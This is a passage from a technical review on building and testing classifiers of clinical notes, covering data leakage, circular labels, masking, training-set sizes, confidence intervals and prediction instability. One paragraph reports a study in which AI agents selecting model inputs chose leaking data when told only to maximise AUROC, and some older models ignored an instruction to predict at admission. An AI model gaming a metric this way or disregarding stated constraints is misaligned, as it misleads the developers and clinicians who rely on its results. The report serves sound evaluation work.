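An AUROC of 0.976 does not show how much the model relied on information that became available later, since some of the codes described conditions already known on arrival, such as long-standing diabetes. Measuring that requires comparing the same model with and without the late inputs. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *LeakBench*, again for structured data only. They predicted death in hospital from what was known 24 hours into 430,731 MIMIC-IV admissions, then added length of stay, procedures and later laboratory values. The late inputs raised the AUROC by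 0.07 and the AUPRC by 0.38.

Those two figures differ because death is rare. Take 1,000 admissions with 20 deaths and a model with an AUROC of 0.93. On average, about 69 of the 980 survivors score higher than a given patient who died. If late inputs ranked every death above every survivor, the AUROC would rise by only 0.07, but the top of the list would change from mostly survivors to only deaths. A reader who sees an AUROC that is only slightly high may therefore miss a severe leak.

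Text written late in a stay can be harder to spot in notes, because it may be labelled as early. One task in *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of language models on clinical text, is to predict length of stay from a patient's "admission notes". These are actually sections extracted from discharge summaries, such as the chief complaint and medical history. A doctor who writes the history at the end of the stay already knows the outcome, and may well leave out complaints that turned out not to matter. Cutting off the end of the summary helps only a little. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) removed everything from the first heading such as "Discharge Disposition" or "Discharge Diagnosis" onwards, but kept the "Brief Hospital Course" section, which is likely to state whether a given event happened during the stay.

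### Labels that come from the same text

Leakage can occur even when every timestamp is in order. In MIMIC-IV, trained staff choose the diagnosis codes after reading the signed notes. If a classifier reads the discharge summary and the developer scores its output against those codes, the test measures how well the classifier imitates a coder. That result is useful for software that helps coders, but it is weak evidence that the classifier can recognise a disease nobody has diagnosed yet. The same caution applies to a 2026 study of training-set size that uses discharge codes as labels.

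The link between notes and labels is tightest when a program writes the labels from the notes. Irany and Akwafuo (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning of GPT Architectures for Parameter-Efficient Clinical Text Classification*, applied a set of rules to 50,000 radiology reports from MIMIC. The rules looked for 14 conditions and allowed for negation and uncertainty. Reports with any positive or uncertain finding (33 percent) went into one class and the rest into the other. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to sort the reports into the same two classes. It was right on 91 percent of the test reports with only the last layers trained, and on 96 percent with the whole network trained. Answering "no disease" every time would have scored 67 percent.

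"Right" here means in agreement with the rules. The study had no test set labelled by clinicians, and the rules would have scored 100 percent. Suppose the rules misread 8 percent of reports (an invented figure). A classifier that agrees with them 96 percent of the time could then be correct on anything from 88 to 96 percent of reports, depending on whether it corrects the rules or makes new mistakes where it disagrees with them. The gain from 91 to 96 percent may mean that the classifier reads reports better, or only that it copies the rules more closely. The reported figures are also inconsistent. With a third of reports positive and 96 percent accuracy, the F1 for the disease class can be at most about 0.95, but the paper gives 0.99.

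Radiology reports make copying easy because much of their wording is standard. In the chest scan collection that Durugöl, Wang and colleagues (2026) used in *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions*, 59 percent of the sentences in the validation reports appear word for word in at least 50 training reports. Their training labels also came from reports, extracted by a language model, but their classifier takes only the scan as input. It therefore cannot score well by spotting the phrase that triggered a label, though it may inherit the report's errors.

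Rule-derived labels can still be used for training, but testing requires a sample of reports that people have labelled without seeing the output of the rules or the classifier.

The same circularity occurs in structured data. The review *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) reports accuracies of 98.75 to 100 percent when the inputs include the measurements that define the disease. Notes can introduce such measurements without the developer noticing. Many progress notes contain a templated block of laboratory results, so a text classifier tested against a computed sepsis label may be reading the same creatinine value used to compute that label.

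### Traces of clinicians' suspicion

An order for a lactate test (lactate rises when tissues get too little oxygen) appears in the record as soon as a doctor places it. So does a request for an infectious diseases consult, or a note template that staff open only for patients they are worried about. A model that reads these entries is using information available at the time, but it may only be detecting that clinicians are already concerned.

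Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that using the order as input is not leakage, since no input comes from the future. They treat the problem as a separate question of whether the information exists at the stage when the tool is supposed to help. The distinction is useful because checking timestamps will never find the problem. For an early-warning tool, though, the practical result is the same as with leakage, because the order is missing when a warning would be useful. The order is fair input for a tool that ranks patients already under investigation.

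These traces matter more for some models than for others, and the best measurements come from sepsis models that use structured data rather than notes. Yang and colleagues cite an evaluation of the early Epic model in which the AUROC was 0.62 over all predictions made before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Excluding predictions made after the first sign of treatment planning lowered it to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Part of such a drop can come from changing which patients and hours are in the test, so the difference of 0.15 doesn't cleanly measure how much the model relied on clinicians' judgement.

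The updated Epic model held up much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four when predictions were counted up to the time the patient met Sepsis-3, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they were counted only up to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. That is good evidence that a model need not depend on doctors' suspicion of sepsis. However, the alerts were live during the study, so doctors may have placed some of those orders because of an alert, and the model would still get credit for being ahead of the doctor.

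Similar checks are possible for text. *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* reports its model's performance separately for septic patients whom staff had screened for sepsis within 30 minutes of triage and for those whom staff had not, who are the patients a warning could help.

### What the remedies leave behind

The obvious way to keep the answer out of a classifier's input is to set a prediction time and discard everything recorded later. Ramadan and colleagues advise using the time when the record system stored each entry, because other timestamps can be misleading. The "present on admission" flag on a diagnosis does not solve the problem, because coders add it after they have assigned the code. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), a structured-data study of deaths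 in intensive care, reports that an audit found its earlier version had used each patient's total length of stay, which is known only when the stay ends. The paper replaces all the results from that version.

A cut-off can also weaken a classifier's results. The Wisconsin opioid classifier, for instance, gave weaker results on first-day notes. A cut-off doesn't remove plans, either, because clinicians write them down in advance. In *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) predicted whether patients would go home the day after spine surgery. Their model still relied heavily on words about discharge, even though they had filtered the notes by time.

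Cho and colleagues also filtered notes differently for the two classes. For patients who went home the day after surgery, they kept only notes from the day of surgery. For everyone else, they dropped notes from the day before discharge onwards. As described, that rule lets in several days of notes for a patient who stayed a week, and a heading such as "postoperative day 3" reveals that the patient stayed. A live tool could not apply the rule, because it would need the discharge date it is trying to predict. The cut-off has to fall at the same point for both classes, which needs care when only one class has an event to count back from.

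**Removing revealing terms.** Masking means deleting the words that reveal the label or replacing them with a blank. Arora, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHT Model*, used it when looking for patients with heart failure who might have transthyretin amyloidosis, a disease in which misfolded protein builds up in the heart and which doctors often diagnose years late. They kept only the medical terms from the notes, then removed "amyloid", "amyloidosis", "infiltrative cardiomyopathy", "ATTR" (the usual abbreviation) and mentions of the pyrophosphate scan that doctors use to diagnose the disease. They also used only encounters before the date of diagnosis.

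The strongest remaining predictors make medical sense. Carpal tunnel syndrome ranked first, and it can appear five to ten years before amyloidosis is diagnosed. Reduced longitudinal strain, an ultrasound measure of how well the heart muscle shortens, ranked second. This predictor may still reflect clinical suspicion despite the masking, because a cardiologist may have measured strain with amyloidosis already in mind. The label is a diagnosis code that Arora and colleagues treat as a sign of clinical suspicion, so patients whom nobody suspected count as negatives. They report no result without the masking, so it is unclear how much the removed words would have added.

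Cho and colleagues compared their text model before and after masking. AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.85 and sensitivity from 0.68 to 0.57, while PPV rose from 0.61 to 0.66. The small drop in AUROC could mean that the masked words mattered little or that the model inferred them from the remaining text. An example in the same group's follow-up, *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026), points to the second possibility. Their procedure masks "tomorrow" in "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", and most readers could fill it back in. They also concede that some of the masked text is legitimate planning. A surgeon's forecast on the evening of the operation is surely fair input for a tool that plans beds for the next day, though a tool that only repeats the forecast may not be needed.

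Masking can also remove real evidence. *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework* describes a classifier for children's respiratory diseases. The study masked words such as "wheeze" and "bronchitis", then dropped the whole chest examination field because its text still contained phrases like "bronchial breath sounds". But a doctor hears those sounds before naming the disease, so a tool for use after the examination ought to have them.

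*Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a protocol for a study of a connective tissue disorder, uses masking more carefully. The researchers plan to score their model with and without the diagnostic vocabulary, because the charts of undiagnosed patients will not contain those words. They plan to retrain the model on masked text if performance falls substantially, for example if positive predictive value drops by more than ten percentage points at the same sensitivity.

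**Excluding screening forms.** If the label comes from a questionnaire, the questionnaire cannot be an input. *Label leakage unmasked* describes autism screening models that were given the same answers a scoring rule had used to produce the label, so the models only had to learn the rule. Removing the form fixes this unless someone has copied the score into a progress note. When the label comes from another source, such as a specialist's later assessment, and staff fill in the form before the tool runs, the form is good evidence and can be kept.

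### A test to apply

Checking a tool for leakage means listing every input, when it entered the record, and who knew what by then. Here is the list for an imagined patient who arrives at 02:00 and a tool that should warn of sepsis at 06:00.

| Input | When it entered the record | Who knew what by then | Fair at 06:00? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission note: "fever, confused since yesterday" | 02:40 | The admitting doctor knew the symptoms | Yes |
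| Blood results | 04:00 | Anyone who opened the chart could see them | Yes |
| Progress note, begun 05:30 and signed 15:00, mentioning antibiotics | Final text at 15:00 | The team suspected sepsis and had begun treatment | Only the text saved by 06:00 |
| Nurse's note: "started sepsis bundle" | 10:15 | The team suspected sepsis | No |
| Discharge summary | Day 6 | The team knew the outcome | No |
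| Sepsis code | After discharge | A coder had read the whole record | No |

The nurse's note would pass a timestamp check if the tool ran again at 11:00. The third column, on who knew what, shows the problem, because by then the team would already know what the alert reported.

Checking inputs by name can miss leaks that tracing them would catch. When Bao and colleagues gave the leaking columns in an artificial data set harmless names, a filter based on a list of forbidden names caught the leak in none of ten runs, down from all ten. A check that traced when each value had become available still caught it every time. They also let AI agents choose the inputs. Agents running on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra picked leaking inputs in all ten runs each when told only to maximise the AUROC, but in none when told to predict at admission. An agent running on Claude Fable 5.1 avoided leaking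 inputs under both instructions, but older models had sometimes ignored the instruction to predict at admission, so a developer who delegates this work should state the moment of prediction and still check the chosen inputs.

*Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) examined a public set of chest X-rays linked to hospital records and found that only 36 percent of the images had labels from the admission when the X-ray was taken. Another 32 percent had labels from a later admission, and the accompanying record values probably came from that later admission too.

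## How many labelled notes and test patients are enough

Developers use labelled notes to train a classifier and to measure how well it works, and each use needs a different number of notes. A few hundred notes may be enough to train a classifier to find diabetes, because most notes about diabetic patients contain "diabetes" or "metformin". The same few hundred notes may include only ten patients with a rarer condition, too few to show how often the classifier misses it. According to *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025), a validation study involves no learning, because it only quantifies the performance of an existing model.

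Researchers often choose the numbers of labelled notes and test patients by habit. *Sample Size in Natural Language Processing within Healthcare Research* (Chaturvedi, Shamsutdinova and colleagues, 2023) looked at eleven papers on shared tasks, competitions in which many teams build programs for the same annotated notes. The tasks used between 288 and 1,243 documents, and none of the papers justified the number. *Heterogeneity of diagnosis and documentation of post-COVID conditions in primary care* used 5,000 notes because a similar study had done well with that many. Studies of prediction models in general are no better. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* reviewed 119 of them from July 2020, and only nine justified their sample size. Of the 94 with enough detail to check, 73 percent used too few patients.

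### More words than notes

Suppose a developer has 300 labelled notes that contain 8,000 distinct words. A logistic regression on word counts must then fit 8,001 weights from only 300 labels. Suppose also that every note contains at least one word found in no other note, such as a misspelling or a street name. Training can then get every note right by giving each of these words a large weight, positive if its note is a positive case and negative if not. This would work just as well if the labels were shuffled at random, so a perfect score on the training notes is not evidence that the classifier has learned anything.

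Learning the quirks of the training notes in this way is called overfitting. Most of the 300 unusual words never appear in new notes, and those that do mislead the classifier. If the only training note that mentions a trombone belongs to a patient with opioid misuse, the classifier gives a higher opioid misuse score to any new patient whose note mentions one.

Developers commonly limit overfitting in two ways. One is to penalise large weights during training, so that a word gets a large weight only if it helps classify many notes. The lasso, a penalty of this kind, sets most weights to exactly zero. The other is to use a pre-trained encoder, which leaves only a few hundred weights to set. The encoder also gives similar embeddings to words with similar uses, so training on a note that mentions heroin helps the classifier with notes that mention fentanyl. Both methods still need labelled notes,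 and fine-tuning, which also adjusts the encoder's weights, adds millions of weights to set.

### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a classifier's performance against the number of notes used to train it. To draw one, a developer trains the classifier on, say, 100, 200 and 400 notes and tests each version on the same held-out notes. The developer should repeat this with several random samples of each size, because any one sample may be unusually easy or hard.

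Most curves rise steeply and then flatten. A common formula for the shape is

AUROC(n) = α − β × n^(−γ)

where n is the number of training notes, α is the plateau, and β and γ set how far below it the curve starts and how fast it climbs. With the invented values α = 0.90, β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the AUROC is 0.80 at 100 notes, 0.85 at 400 and 0.89 at 10,000. Each fourfold increase in labelling halves the remaining distance to the plateau, so the second thousand notes are worth much less than the first.

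A small pilot can therefore suggest how much a classifier would gain from more labelling. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) fitted this formula to classifiers of chest X-rays and found that the slope at only 50 training images strongly correlated with the final plateau. That result comes from images, and a curve fitted to a few small samples must be extended far beyond them, so developers who rely on a pilot should check the forecast as the labels come in.

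### The 600-note result

*Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification* (Chaturvedi, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of this question for hospital notes. The researchers asked whether the 200 to 500 documents that clinical researchers usually annotate are enough. Using discharge notes and diagnosis codes from MIMIC-III, they built a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of ten codes, including hypertension, atrial fibrillation, acute kidney failure and urinary tract infection.

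Chaturvedi and colleagues used BERT, a pre-trained encoder they left unchanged, to turn each note into an embedding. They then trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to predict the diagnosis code from the embedding. They varied the training set from 100 to 10,000 notes, drew ten random training sets at each size, tested every model on 5,000 held-out notes and averaged the results. The curves of accuracy against training size differed considerably between diagnoses. Training sets of 100 to 300 notes were often too small, but for all ten diagnoses 600 notes gave at least 95 percent of the accuracy reached with 10,000.

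Chaturvedi and colleagues then examined whether vocabulary explained the differences between diagnoses. For each diagnosis, they fitted a lasso logistic regression to word counts and called a word "strong" if its weight was above 0.1 or below −0.1, and "noisy" otherwise. After they excluded hypertension as an outlier, accuracy at 10,000 notes was about 0.04 higher for every 100 additional strong words and about 0.02 lower for every 100 additional noisy words. Diagnoses with many strong and few noisy words also had steeper learning curves. In the diabetes task, models trained on 1,000 and 12,000 notes both ranked "diabetes", "metformin" and "dm" at the top, but the smaller model also gave some weight to "with", "and" and "hospital". They conclude that extra notes mainly teach a model which words to ignore, and that cutting long documents down to their relevant parts may help more than labelling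 more documents.

That is plausible, but the word effects were estimated from nine diagnoses, and a diagnosis with a larger vocabulary will tend to have more "noisy" words under this definition. The effects are better used as a rough guide than as rates for planning.

The paper's recommendation of at least 600 "gold standard" annotations has narrower support than its wording suggests. All ten diagnoses are common. The rarest, esophageal reflux, has 6,326 records in a database of about 59,000 admissions, and ten codes picked at random from the thousands in use would be unlikely to all be this common. The labels are billing codes, which coders chose after reading the same notes, and nobody annotated the notes by hand.

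Accuracy also makes this criterion easy to meet. If training on 10,000 notes gives an accuracy of 0.80, 95 percent of that is 0.76, or 24 errors per 100 notes instead of 20. The criterion is useless for a condition with a prevalence of 0.05 or less, because a program that flags nobody meets it without any training notes.

### Tasks that needed more notes, or fewer

Yoo, Viggiano and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Approach to Consumer Wearable Postmarket Surveillance*, got a very different result at the same size. They searched Stanford's records for notes saying that a smartwatch or similar device had detected atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. They fine-tuned Clinical-Longformer, an encoder that accepts up to 4,096 tokens, on training sets of four sizes and tested it on 600 hand-labelled notes, 105 of them positive.

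| Training notes | F1 | Sensitivity | PPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 5,000 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 15,000 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

When trained on 600 notes, the classifier was less accurate than a program that flags nobody, which would have scored about 0.82 on this test set.

The task probably explains part of the difference. Every note in the collection mentioned a wearable device, and some mentioned atrial fibrillation for other reasons, so the classifier had to work out whether the device had reported the rhythm, which the presence of a word like "metformin" would not settle. The methods also differed, and fine-tuning a whole encoder takes more data than training a random forest on fixed embeddings. The comparison with 600 is also not quite fair, because a program wrote the training labels,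 by a method described below, and some of them were wrong.

Even tens of thousands of hand-labelled notes do not guarantee good results for every class. In *Automated ICD-10–Anchored Classification of Primary Care Text Data*, Haag, Grischott and colleagues (2026) started with 53,481 German-language entries from Swiss general practitioners' records and cut them to 38,728, mainly by dropping entries that had only an administrative code. They then trained one classifier to assign 47 categories. The F1 averaged over categories was 0.86, but they report that only around half of the categories reached 0.8. For both figures to hold, the better half must have averaged at least 0.92.

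The number of examples does not fully explain why some categories did badly. Vitamin D deficiency reached an F1 of 1.0, while "unclear diagnosis" reached 0.54 and congenital malformations 0.52. Doctors write "vitamin D deficiency" in much the same way every time, but they describe an unclear diagnosis in many different ways. Haag and colleagues suggest that fewer than 100 examples may be enough for a category with well-defined terms. Their entries had a median length of only 15 tokens, so the result may not apply to a discharge summary of several pages.

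Other studies needed fewer labelled notes. In *Autonomous International Classification of Diseases Coding Using Pretrained Language Models*, performance levelled off at about 500 records. In *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open LLM, matched a second human annotator on four sets of reports after fine-tuning on 43 to 100 of them. A model already trained on a large amount of text needs fewer examples to learn a developer's task, and some LLMs classify from written instructions without any training labels.

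These numbers range from 43 to 5,000, so relying on any one of them is risky. A learning curve based on the hospital's own notes can be more informative, if it plots sensitivity and PPV instead of accuracy.

### Labels written by rules

When hand labels are too expensive, developers can write rules that label notes automatically and train the classifier on those labels. This method, called weak supervision, replaces a small number of careful labels with a large number of cheaper, less accurate ones.

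Yoo and colleagues first labelled 600 development notes by hand to see how clinicians described a device's warning. They turned the patterns into eight labelling functions, small programs that each look for one pattern. One function matched a device followed by a verb and the rhythm, as in "Wearable notified AF". It had a PPV of 0.91 but a sensitivity of only 0.42, and the other functions also had high PPV and low sensitivity. Snorkel, an open-source framework, then ran all eight functions and fitted a statistical model to their outputs. Such a model estimates each function's accuracy, largely from how often the functions agree, and gives every note a probability of being positive. The combined labeller had a PPV of 0.84 and a sensitivity of 0.72.

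Finally, they applied the labeller to all 56,924 notes and fine-tuned the encoder on samples of the result. The classifier had a sensitivity of 0.81, so it found about ten more of the 105 positive test notes than the labeller did. The main attraction of the method is that an encoder trained on a rule's output can also recognise similar wording that the rule's author didn't think of.

The drawback is that rules make the same mistake every time, and such mistakes do not average out. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) gives a formula for this, tested on medical images. The error of a classifier trained on both kinds of label has two parts. One shrinks as the effective number of labels grows:

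effective number = n_gold + λ × n_weak

Here n_gold is the number of careful labels, n_weak is the number of weak labels, and λ is the value of a weak label relative to a careful one. If λ is 0.2, then 5,000 rule-made labels count as much as 1,000 careful ones. The other part of the error comes from systematic mistakes in the weak labels, and only careful labels reduce it. For example, if none of the rules recognises "her watch buzzed and showed a funny rhythm", every such note enters the training set as negative, and adding more weakly labelled notes only repeats the mistake.

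When a classifier is trained on labels generated by rules (weak supervision) instead of by hand, its accuracy depends on the rules. Humbert-Droz, Mukherjee and Gevaert (2022), in *Strategies to Address the Lack of Labeled Data for Supervised Machine Learning*, trained classifiers to find symptoms in Stanford outpatient notes. They used diagnosis codes as labels for more than 500,000 notes and weak supervision to label more than 800,000. Weak supervision improved sensitivity by 10 percent on average, which fits the evidence that codes omit much of what clinicians write. In *Automatic identification of diagnosis from hospital discharge letters*, a weakly supervised classifier of Italian letters about bronchiolitis, a lung infection in infants, came close to one trained on hand labels. A simpler way of generating the labels produced far more errors and a much worse classifier.

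An LLM can also write the training labels, but its mistakes follow patterns too. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) tested two fixes on four general text collections: dropping the labels with the lowest LLM confidence, and combining several of the LLM's answers. These fixes recovered only 60 to 75 percent of the performance lost by not using human labels.

The useful comparison is the crossover point, the number of hand labels at which ordinary training overtakes weak supervision. This number depends on the model, and in *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) it was higher with an encoder pre-trained on scientific text. A project with far fewer hand labels than its crossover point gains from rules, but it still needs people to label notes. Yoo and colleagues labelled 1,200 notes by hand, half for writing the rules and half for the test.

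### What twenty cases can show

If a test set contains 20 patients with the condition and the classifier flags 18, its sensitivity in the test is 0.90, but another 20 patients would probably give a different figure. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the test were repeated many times, about 95 percent of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true value.

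The simplest method, the Wald interval, takes the observed proportion p among n patients and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 18 of 20 it gives 0.77 to 1.03, and a sensitivity above 1 is impossible. For 20 of 20 it gives an interval of zero width, as if 20 patients had proved that the classifier never misses anyone. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, warn that the method is unreliable for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1. The Wilson interval is safer:

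(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 18 of 20 it gives 0.70 to 0.97, and for 20 of 20 it gives 0.84 to 1.

| Cases found | Sensitivity | 95 percent interval | Admissions needed at a prevalence of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.97 | 400 |
| 45 of 50 | 0.90 | 0.79 to 0.96 | 1,000 |
| 180 of 200 | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 4,000 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.88 to 0.92 | 20,000 |

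A test on only 20 patients who have the condition can barely distinguish a classifier that misses 3 in 100 such patients from one that misses 30 in 100. Past the first few dozen of these patients, halving the width of the confidence interval around the miss rate takes about four times as many.

How precisely a test set measures sensitivity depends on how many of its patients have the condition, so a large test set can still be too small. Mukherjee and colleagues tested LLMs on 380 notes for 29 conditions. A condition present in 5 percent of those notes would have 19 positive cases. Haag and colleagues had 5,810 test entries, but their whole collection had only 97 entries for dementia, the rarest category. A 15 percent test share would include about 15 of them.

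### Planning a test of the right size

Researchers can work the calculation backwards and find the number of patients that would give an interval narrow enough to be useful. Whittle and colleagues suggest a width of 0.1 or less, which corresponds to a standard error (SE) of 0.1 / (2 × 1.96), or 0.0255. Their formulas for the total number of patients N are

N for sensitivity = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (SE² × prevalence)

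N for PPV = PPV² × (1 − PPV) / (SE² × prevalence × sensitivity)

The imagined classifier, tested on 1,000 admissions, had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a PPV of 0.50 at a prevalence of 0.05. Estimating sensitivity with the suggested precision would require about 4,920 admissions, 246 of them with the condition. Estimating PPV would require about 4,800, and estimating specificity, which was 0.96, would require only 63. With 1,000 admissions, the Wilson interval for sensitivity runs from 0.67 to 0.89.

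The formulas require a guess at the test's results, usually taken from the study that developed the model. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend repeating the calculation with less favourable guesses. They also argue against the common rule of thumb that 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without are enough. In their example, testing a model that uses structured data to predict which patients admitted with covid-19 will deteriorate required 949 patients, 408 of whom deteriorated. Calibration was the most demanding part.

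To show why assessing calibration takes so many patients, Riley and colleagues simulated 100 validation studies, each with 100 patients, of a model whose predicted risks were exactly right. Among patients with a predicted risk of 0.90, the observed risk ranged from about 0.6 to 1 across studies. In many of these studies, researchers would have wrongly concluded that the model was miscalibrated. With 949 patients, the calibration curves mostly stayed within a band 0.05 to 0.15 wide. A stricter precision target would have required 2,137 patients and improved the curves only slightly, so they judged 949 a sensible size.

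A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, and the choice of notes can distort a result in ways that no formula detects. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, a study of Japanese primary care, the team had the resources to annotate only 802 of 2,020 candidate notes. Patients in the remaining notes had a median age of 3, compared with 15 in the annotated notes. Yoo and colleagues chose test notes in which a word such as "alert" or "detect" appeared near the device's name. This gave them more positive cases to count, but the PPV they measured may not hold for the rest of the collection.

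### Several notes from one patient

A hospital patient may have dozens of notes and several admissions. MIMIC-III contains 58,976 admissions from 46,520 patients, according to the 2023 paper by Chaturvedi and colleagues. If a developer splits notes or admissions at random, some patients end up in both the training and test sets.

Putting the same patient's notes in both the training and test sets inflates the results, because a classifier can learn to recognise the patient. Suppose a man with chronic heart failure is admitted twice, and his notes share a pasted paragraph about his pacemaker and his job as a ferry captain. If the first admission is in the training set, labelled positive, the classifier gives "ferry" a positive weight. If the second is in the test set, also labelled positive, the classifier gets it right partly because of that word, which would not help it classify a new patient.

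To prevent this, the developer assigns each patient, with all their notes, to either the training set or the test set. Humbert-Droz and colleagues split their 93,277 patients this way, and *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models* describes a patient-level split intended to prevent leakage. The post-covid study avoided the problem by taking one note per patient. Haag and colleagues describe balancing the categories across the split but not keeping each patient's entries together. Another kind of overlap may matter more in their data. Many entries are only a few words long, such as "hypertension" or "low back pain", so the same text probably appears in both sets under different patients. The test may therefore partly measure memorization of these entries, although the same short phrases would also recur when the classifier is in use.

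Repeated notes also make confidence intervals too narrow. Suppose the 200 positive notes in a test come from 20 patients with ten notes each, and the classifier gets all ten right for 18 patients and all ten wrong for two. It gets 180 of 200 notes right, and the formula gives an interval of 0.85 to 0.93. But the test contained only 20 independent cases, so the interval should be 0.70 to 0.97. Researchers can avoid the error by counting each patient once or by resampling whole patients.

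### Looking at the test set more than once

A test set gives a fair estimate only if nobody has used it to make choices. If 20 versions of a classifier all had a true sensitivity of 0.80, their measured sensitivities on a test set with 50 positive cases would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.057. If their errors were unrelated, the best of the 20 would score about 0.91 on average, so a developer who picked that version and reported its score would overstate its sensitivity by about 0.11. With 500 positive cases, the overstatement would be about 0.03. Real versions of one classifier make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller.

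This can happen without anyone training on the test notes. Yoo and colleagues kept their 600 test notes out of the fine-tuning, but they chose the labeller by its F1 on those notes. For each run, they also reported whichever snapshot of the model saved during training had the highest F1 on the same notes. Their F1 of 0.83 is therefore probably a little too high, although the choice of snapshot cannot explain a gap as large as the one between 0.48 and 0.81.

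The usual safeguard is to make every choice of model, snapshot and threshold on a third set of notes, the validation set, and to use the test set only once, at the end. Haag and colleagues divided their data this way, with 70 percent for training and 15 percent each for validation and testing. This leaves fewer notes for training, which matters most when notes are scarce. Cross-validation, which rotates which notes are used for training and testing, makes better use of small collections, as long as the developer also makes those choices separately within each round.

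### One patient's risk after refitting

A model can perform well on a large, clean test set and still give an individual patient a risk estimate that depends on chance. Three studies have measured this, all using structured or simulated data rather than notes.

Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, used data from a trial of 40,830 people with heart attacks, 7 percent of whom died within 30 days. They fitted a lasso logistic regression with eight predictors, such as age and blood pressure, first to everyone and then to a random sample of 500. To see how much each model depended on its data, they used bootstrapping. They drew a new sample of the same size from the original patients, with some patients appearing more than once and others not at all, then refitted the model and predicted everyone's risk again. They repeated this hundreds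 of times.

For a person whose original predicted risk was 0.20, the refitted models based on the full data gave risks between 0.15 and 0.25, while the models based on 500 patients gave risks from about 0 to 0.8. The AUROC barely reflected this difference. It lay between 0.77 and 0.82 for 95 percent of the small-sample models, because it averages over all pairs of patients and errors on individuals largely cancel.

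Neural networks add a source of chance of their own. Training starts from random weights and takes the cases in random order, so two runs on identical data can give different models. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained each model 100 times and measured the range that held the middle 95 percent of a patient's predicted risks. In their simulated data, all the models were right about 73 or 74 percent of the time. For patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, the ranges had these widths:

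| What changed between runs | Training cases | Logistic regression | Two-layer neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training sample | 500 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| The training sample | 5,000 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Only the random start and order | 500 | 0 | 0.14 |

In Miller and Blume's figures for 500 cases, the effect of random starts is 0.14, less than a third of the effect of a new training sample, though they describe the two as comparable. An effect of 0.14 is still enough to move a patient across a threshold.

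The choice of method can also change a patient's estimated risk. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five kinds of model to 6,087 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. Three of the models had an AUROC of 0.84. One patient's estimated risk was 0.028 under one of these three and about 0.012 under the other two, so only the first estimate was above the 0.02 threshold for further investigation.

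Some of this variation is harmless. Riley and colleagues point out that a patient whose estimated risk ranges from 0.3 to 1 gets the same treatment throughout that range if the threshold is 0.1, and that a model with unstable individual predictions can still improve outcomes across a population. Miller and Blume likewise found that the widest ranges in the heart attack data were mostly well above the threshold of 0.07. The variation matters more when a clinician uses the number itself to counsel a patient, or when many patients are close to the threshold.

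Classifiers that read notes usually have far more weights than any of these models, and often fewer training cases, so there is little reason to expect them to be steadier. Published learning curves don't show whether they are, because they report averages. Chaturvedi and colleagues, for example, trained ten models at each size and reported the mean, so readers can't tell whether the ten agreed about any particular patient. A developer can check by retraining the classifier repeatedly on resampled patients and counting how many patients change from flagged to unflagged. Riley and colleagues suggest at least 200 repetitions, which takes little compute for a logistic regression but a lot for a large encoder. More training data is the surest remedy, though *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) proposes building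 the resampling into training, so that the model gives steadier predictions from the data it has.

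## Combining numbers and text

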